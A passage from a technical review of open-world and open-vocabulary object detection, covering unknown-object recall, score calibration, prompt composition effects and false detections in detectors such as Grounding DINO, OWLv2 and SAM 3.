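| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% | 62.4% | – | – |
| DEUS | 2026 | – | – | 65.1% | 66.2% |

The last two columns exist because the benchmark contained duplicated annotations. If a zebra has two annotations and the detector returns one box, the second annotation can count as a missed object. When Heo and colleagues reran PROB and OrthogonalDet after the correction, their unknown recall was 9 to 12 points higher than the published figures. (NEST stands in the left-hand columns because Zhang and colleagues compare it with the original figures.)

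DEUS and NEST also cannot be ranked against each other, because NEST returns at most 100 boxes per image while DEUS returns a varying number, which can raise unknown recall. Progress since 2021 has still been large. Zohar and colleagues list as an upper bound a Deformable DETR trained with labels for the unknown classes, which found 31.6% of the unknown objects. NEST found a larger share without those labels.

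Performance may be lower on other kinds of images. On satellite and aerial photographs, DEUS detected 58.1% of the unknown objects in the first task and 28.1% in the second, compared with 23.7% and 8.9% for OrthogonalDet.

### What counts as an object?

Hosoya and colleagues argue that the task is ill-posed because it doesn't define which unknown objects a detector should put boxes on. For known classes, the annotations settle this, but an unknown object can be anything. Even a rule to detect every object would leave it unclear whether a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights count as objects. This problem doesn't arise in image classification, where the input is one picture and the only question is whether it belongs to a known class.

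Precision on unknown objects has no definite value unless it is clear which objects count, so Hosoya and colleagues limited their tests to broad groups such as animals. They propose limiting the task in the same way, to unknown objects from a broader group, or super-class, that also contains the known ones. For example, an app that recognises some animal species should report other animals as unknown and ignore cars. A driver-assistance system could do the same with traffic signs it has not learned. Annotators can then mark every object that counts, and unknown objects should be easier to find because they resemble known ones.

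The restriction excludes some of the most important cases. For example, a car that detects only unknown traffic signs and vehicles would not report a sofa on the motorway. Joseph and colleagues motivate the broader task with robots and self-driving cars, whose developers cannot list in advance everything the machines will encounter.

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, defines an object as the smallest visible entity of some interest to an observer. On this definition, a tyre is an object for a mechanic and usually not for a driver. What counts as an object therefore varies with the observer, but developers of a driving system could settle it for their own purpose by counting anything on the road that a car should not hit. This rule would include a sofa and leave out the tyres of the car in front. They would have to write the rule before annotating the test images, and the results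 would apply only to that rule.

Super-classes don't remove every ambiguity either. Hosoya and colleagues say that the choice of super-class is arbitrary. The word "unknown" can also be unclear. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new type of destroyer, which is a warship and therefore a ship. If "ship" is a known class, the label "ship" is correct for the destroyer, even though the detector has never seen one like it.

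I think the objection rules out reporting a precision for unknown objects in general. It is a weaker argument against building detectors for them, because a bounding box around a sofa is useful even if people disagree about whether a tyre counts as an object.

### Can an "unknown" score be read as a probability?

An "unknown" score of 0.8 would be a probability if 80% of the boxes with that score held an unknown object. Measuring that percentage requires a rule for what counts as an object, and none of the methods above trains its score to match it.

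When a detector is trained on pseudo-labels, its "unknown" output learns to predict which regions the labelling rule will select. OW-DETR's rule always selects five regions per image, so the number of positive examples does not depend on how many unknown objects the image contains. In the examples that Zohar and colleagues show, most of OW-DETR's "unknown" detections have scores below 10%, even when they are correct.

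ORE's energy test comes closer, because it compares two fitted distributions. Let $\xi_k(E)$ and $\xi_u(E)$ be the heights of the known and unknown curves at energy $E$, and let $\pi$ be the share of detected objects that are unknown. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid E) = \frac{\pi\, \xi_u(E)}{\pi\, \xi_u(E) + (1-\pi)\, \xi_k(E)}$$

ORE switches to "unknown" where the two curves cross. At that point, the formula for the probability that an object is unknown reduces to $\pi$, the share of objects that are unknown. If 2% of objects are unknown, an object at the switching point has a 2% chance of being unknown. For that chance to reach 50%, the curve for unknown objects, $\xi_u$, would have to be 49 times as high as the curve for known objects. A developer who knew $\pi$ could compute the probability, but $\pi$ depends on where the detector is used, and fitting $\xi_u$ requires labelled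 unknown objects.

PROB expresses objectness as a probability, but the value is the height of a bell curve relative to its peak. Converting it into the chance that a region holds an object would also require a curve for background and the share of regions that hold objects. The value also depends on an adjustable parameter, $\tau$. Changing $\tau$ from 1.3 to 0.5 raises the elephant's objectness from 0.59 to 0.82 for the same picture and network. Zohar and colleagues chose 1.3 by comparing results at different settings. With 0.5, PROB's unknown recall on the first task was almost the same (19.3%), but it gave only 1,428 unknown objects a known label, compared with 5,195 at 1.3. Zohar and colleagues also acknowledge that scores for known and unknown objects relate differently to confidence, because the two rely on different kinds of supervision.

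DEUS can give the same features different "unknown" scores in different images. It adjusts a box's "unknown" logit by how far the box's difference $s_u - s_k$ lies above or below the average for all boxes in the image, measured in units of their spread. Suppose an elephant's difference is 1.0 and the spread is 0.5. The elephant lies 3 units above the average if that average is −0.5, but only 1 unit above it if the average is 0.5.

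A developer could still calibrate any of these scores on fully annotated images from where the detector will be used, as long as the mix of objects stays similar. The standard open-world benchmarks have no validation set for this, and their test annotations are so sparse that the estimated probability would be too low. Calibration is more practical within a super-class such as traffic signs, where annotators can mark every relevant object.

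## Detectors that take their class list from a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector takes its list of classes as text each time it runs. A user who types "elephant" gets boxes on elephants without retraining anything, which seems to remove the problem of unknown classes. But the detector can answer only with names from the prompt, so the prompt becomes the new closed list. (Open-world detectors, by contrast, have to find unknown objects without ever receiving their names.)

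### Matching boxes to names

Most of these detectors match pictures with text as CLIP does, by comparing feature vectors. A text encoder turns each name in the prompt into a vector $t$, and the detector computes a vector $v$ for each candidate box. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, describe the score as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

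$$s = \cos(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

A detector rescales this similarity and passes it through either a softmax over the names in the prompt or a separate sigmoid for each name.

Suppose a box on an elephant has a similarity of 0.24 to "cow", 0.21 to "horse", 0.20 to "sheep" and 0.30 to "elephant". Multiplying by 100 gives logits of 24, 21, 20 and 30. For the sigmoid version, let the detector also subtract 25 from each logit.

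| Prompt | "cow", softmax | "cow", sigmoid | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 1.00 | 0.27 | cow |
| cow, horse, sheep | 0.94 | 0.27 | cow |
| cow, horse, sheep, elephant | 0.002 | 0.27 | elephant |

If the prompt contains only one class name, softmax gives it a score of 1.00 whatever the picture shows, unless the detector adds a background vector. The sigmoid score for "cow" does not depend on the other names in the prompt, but if "elephant" is missing, a detector with any threshold below 0.27 still outputs the wrong label.

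*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) restates the closed-world assumption for these models as the assumption that the prompt includes every class that appears. If the prompt leaves out "elephant", an elephant can be an unknown object even for a network that saw thousands of elephants in training.

Separate sigmoids don't always make the scores independent. GLIP and Grounding DINO mix the words of the prompt into the image features before they score any box, so $v$ depends on the whole prompt. OWLv2 keeps text and image separate until the final comparison. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 14,980 forest pictures in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. GLIP's average precision for "person" was 48.6% when the prompt contained only that name and 58.7%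 when it also contained "gloves". OWLv2's was 58.0% with both prompts.

### Prompts without the right names

Miller and colleagues ran seven open-vocabulary detectors twice on 4,952 COCO images. In the first run, the prompt listed all 80 classes, and they collected the correct detections. In the second, the prompt left out every class annotators had marked in the image, so any box was an open-set error.

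The detectors made between about 113,000 and 1,486,000 such errors. These totals mean little because there was no minimum score, and several detectors returned their maximum of 100 or 300 boxes for every picture. A score threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections also kept so many errors that only 6% to 22% of the accepted boxes were correct. With a threshold strict enough for 95% precision, even the best detector lost more than half of its correct detections.

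The more accurate detectors were no better at separating correct detections from errors, although Vaze and colleagues had found such a link for ordinary classifiers. ViLD had the highest average precision of the seven detectors but did this worst.

#### Adding words that mean nothing

A user could try adding entries to the class list for unknown objects to match instead of the real class names. Miller and colleagues added random strings such as "braxl" to the prompt, or random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors for the real names. The detector then discards any box that best matches one of these additions. The table gives precision at the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct detections remaining after the additions.

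| Detector | Added to the prompt | Open-set errors | Precision | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | nothing | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 43.0% |
| | 100 random words | 239,118 | 27.0% | 40.1% |
| ViLD | nothing | 1,485,600 | 7.5% | 46.4% |
| | 100 random words | 1,088,725 | 2.7% | 47.3% |
| VLDet | nothing | 112,954 | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| | 5 random vectors | 1,382 | 91.3% | 25.8% |
| Detic | nothing | 495,200 | 8.1% | 39.1% |
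| | 100 random vectors | 0 | 100% | 0.7% |

OV-DETR improved considerably while losing only three points. VLDet reached 91.3%, but by then it had lost 43% of its correct detections, and Detic had lost nearly all of its own. ViLD made fewer errors but became worse at distinguishing them from correct detections. Miller and colleagues found no design feature that explained which detectors benefit, so a developer would have to test each one.

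A catch-all prompt such as "object" has a different weakness, which is that it gets lower confidence than a specific class name even when both are correct. When Soon and Hsieh changed the prompt from "a dog" to "an object", and did the same for seven other classes, Grounding DINO's average confidence for the same boxes in the same images fell from 0.40 to 0.19. A specific class name that is slightly wrong can therefore outscore "object".

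### Asking for something that is not there

*Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) is named after a picture of a golden retriever that Grounding DINO confidently labels "tractor" when prompted with that word. To test how common such errors are, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf prompted detectors with one class at a time on LVIS, a dataset of 1,203 classes whose annotators recorded some of the classes absent from each picture. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, one version of LLMDet, a newer detector of the same family as Grounding DINO, returned 2.4 false boxes per picture for each absent class.

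They trace the error to the layers that mix text into the image, where each part of the picture takes in a weighted average of the words in the prompt. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to one. If "tractor" is the only word, the part of the picture showing the dog has to take in "tractor". This is the same forced choice as in the last layer of a classifier, but it happens inside the network. Adding the name of something that is in the picture, such as "grass", to the prompt usually removes the error, while adding more absent classes does not.

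False boxes were somewhat more common in pictures with many medium-sized or large objects. This suggests that the detector finds a real object and labels it as something that isn't in the picture, as with the elephant labelled "cow".

Ruis and colleagues fix this by adding "attention sinks", neutral tokens at the end of the prompt that absorb the surplus weight. The detector discards any box whose best match is a sink. The right-hand column below shows average precision at a threshold that allows only one false box per 20 prompts for an absent class.

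| Detector | AP, false boxes ignored | AP, false boxes limited |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 39.6% | 9.8% |
| Grounding DINO with sinks | 35.9% | 15.2% |
| LLMDet (Swin-B) | 46.6% | 12.5% |
| LLMDet (Swin-B) with sinks | 49.9% | 34.9% |
| OV-DINO | 34.9% | 31.6% |

OV-DINO, which the paper classifies as a detector that compares text and image only at the end, hardly needs the repair. Sinks help LLMDet far more than they help Grounding DINO, and the best kind of sink depends on the model.

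Training on absent classes also helps, but perhaps only for those classes. Grounding DINO, which had been trained on COCO, handled absent COCO classes fairly well but did badly on the same pictures when the prompt used LVIS class names.

### Objects that the prompt leaves out

Real prompts usually name only some of the objects in a picture. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave detectors prompts that named eight of the 80 COCO classes. In one picture, Grounding DINO-L labelled a vase "bowl" with a score of 0.29 because the prompt included "bowl" but not "vase".

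They then supplied extra names as context. CLIP picks eight likely names for the picture from the LVIS list, and a filter removes any closely related to the user's classes, because a related name can lower the score of a correct detection. The detector receives the remaining names along with the user's eight classes, but can output only the user's classes.

| Added to the eight names | Wrong labels per 100 unnamed objects | AP, named classes |
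|---|---|---|
| nothing | 52.1 | 55.8% |
| 24 attention sinks | 24.6 | 63.8% |
| names guessed from the picture | 10.6 | 68.6% |
| both | 6.9 | 67.8% |

LLMDet-L's wrong labels fell from 58.3 to 24.8 per 100 with guessed names. The main evaluation kept boxes with scores as low as 0.05, so a user who sets a higher threshold would probably see fewer errors in every row.

Adding the names of objects in the picture to the prompt raised Grounding DINO-L's average precision by 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent classes raised it by 0.7. The detector could not use any of the added names as labels, so the gain came from their effect on the image features. When the prompt already listed all 80 classes, the extra names lowered average precision by 2.3 points.

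These methods stop the detector from calling the vase a bowl, but they give the user no box for it.

### Calibration

Even when the prompt names the right class, the score is not the probability that the box is correct. Soon and Hsieh found that Grounding DINO's average confidence was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones with the same prompt wording. A threshold of 0.13 finds half of the small objects, and a threshold of 0.48 finds half of the large ones. The scores were too low for objects of every size, especially small ones. Raising all the scores would fix that, but it would also raise the score of the "tractor" label on the dog.

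Calibration also depends on the class list. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, studied models that return a set of plausible names for each pixel. Using a list of 150 names and a conformal method, they set a threshold at which the set should miss the correct name for at most 10% of pixels. When the list grew to 845 names, CAT-Seg missed the correct name for up to 15.4% of pixels, while another model, SED, returned far more names than it needed.

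They fixed this by scoring each name against a fixed set of reference names, whatever other names the user asks for. Adding names then doesn't change the existing scores, so the guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers only pixels whose correct name was on the original list, so it doesn't apply to an elephant if "elephant" wasn't on that list.

### A separate score for presence

SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, outlines every object that matches a short phrase. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split its score into two factors:

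$$\text{score} = P(\text{match} \mid \text{phrase present}) \times P(\text{phrase present})$$

Multiplying the match score by the presence score looks much like the factorisation that softmax leaves incomplete. Here the model learns the second factor, the presence score, because its training data include phrases for things that are not in the picture, some of them chosen to fool it. If an elephant matches "cow" at 0.96 but the presence score for "cow" is 0.05, the product is 0.048. However, the presence score applies to the whole picture. If a real cow stands beside the elephant, "cow" is present, and only the match score can keep the label off the elephant.

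The presence score can also suppress correct detections. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that this happens for concepts such as camouflaged objects, even though part of the network locates them.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, used 2,146 edited pictures to test whether such systems accept a misleading name. For example, they asked for a giraffe when the picture showed a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern, a polar bear when it showed a teddy bear in snow, and a living dove when it showed a dove made of crystal. The table shows how often each system accepted the wrong name.

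| System | Pattern | Setting | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

These pictures are meant to deceive, so the rates will be lower on ordinary photographs, but the ranking is still useful. Grounded SAM 2, which gets its boxes from a text-prompted detector, nearly always reports a detection.

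### General multimodal models

The last row of that table adds GPT-5.5, a general model that reads images and text, to check SAM 3's answers. This check more than halved errors about material but increased errors about setting. It is the closest available measurement of how well such a model answers "none of these", though it tests only whether the model rejects one misleading name at a time.

General models can locate objects, usually by writing the coordinates of each box as text. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model from 2025, on 1,900 COCO pictures. When the prompt listed eight classes, the model returned 1,430 boxes, of which 564 (39%) matched an object of the right class. The other 61% include badly placed boxes as well as invented objects. When the prompt listed all 80 classes but the model could still answer only with the eight, the share of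 boxes that matched fell to 30%. The model could not label an object "none of these" and could only leave it out. Newer and larger models may well do better.

When a model writes a box as text, the box has no score unless one is computed from the model's internal values. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) computes such a score for each object a model mentions, to flag invented objects. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that neither internal confidence nor strong attention establishes that an object is present. It discusses checking with an open-vocabulary detector instead, but notes that the detector's scores change with the wording of the prompt and can be high for background texture.

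### Is a very large vocabulary enough?

If the prompt could name nearly everything, few objects would be left to mislabel. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Grounding DINO-L with all 80 classes and discarded detections outside the user's eight, its average precision on those eight rose from 55.8% to 72.0%. The list doesn't have to contain an object's exact name, since removing the COCO names from the bank that CLIP chose from lowered the score by only about one point. Presumably a similar name is enough. An elephant could be labelled "rhinoceros" instead of "cow", and a user who asked only for cows would never see that mistake. SAM 3's training data contain four million different phrases, so the supply of names is hardly what limits this approach.

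Long lists also cause errors, though. If each absent name has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold on a given box, and the names are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 8% with 80 names and 70% with 1,203. The real increase is smaller because similar names get similar scores. Miller and colleagues saw such an effect in image classifiers, where adding related classes to the list worsened both accuracy and the rejection of unknown classes. *The Devil Is in the Fine-Grained Details* found that most open-vocabulary detectors struggle to tell similar descriptions apart, and a long list has many of those.

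Large vocabularies also cause a practical problem. Grounding DINO splits them into chunks, as Munim and colleagues note. The detector therefore checks an elephant against many chunks that don't include "elephant". Each of these is a short prompt for absent classes, which is the case where this kind of detector does worst.

A class name in the prompt helps only if the detector puts a good box on the object. *ProCal* (2026) found that two-stage open-vocabulary detectors often rank an object below background if its class had no training boxes. In one of the paper's pictures, the detector boxed only part of an elephant and labelled another part "umbrella".

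The optimistic case seems right for someone who wants a few classes and can have software name the surrounding objects. Even then, Grounding DINO-L gave a wrong label to about 11% of unnamed objects, and LLMDet-L to about 25%. The case is much weaker for a robot that has to notice whatever lies in its path, because a person or program must first think of each object's name.
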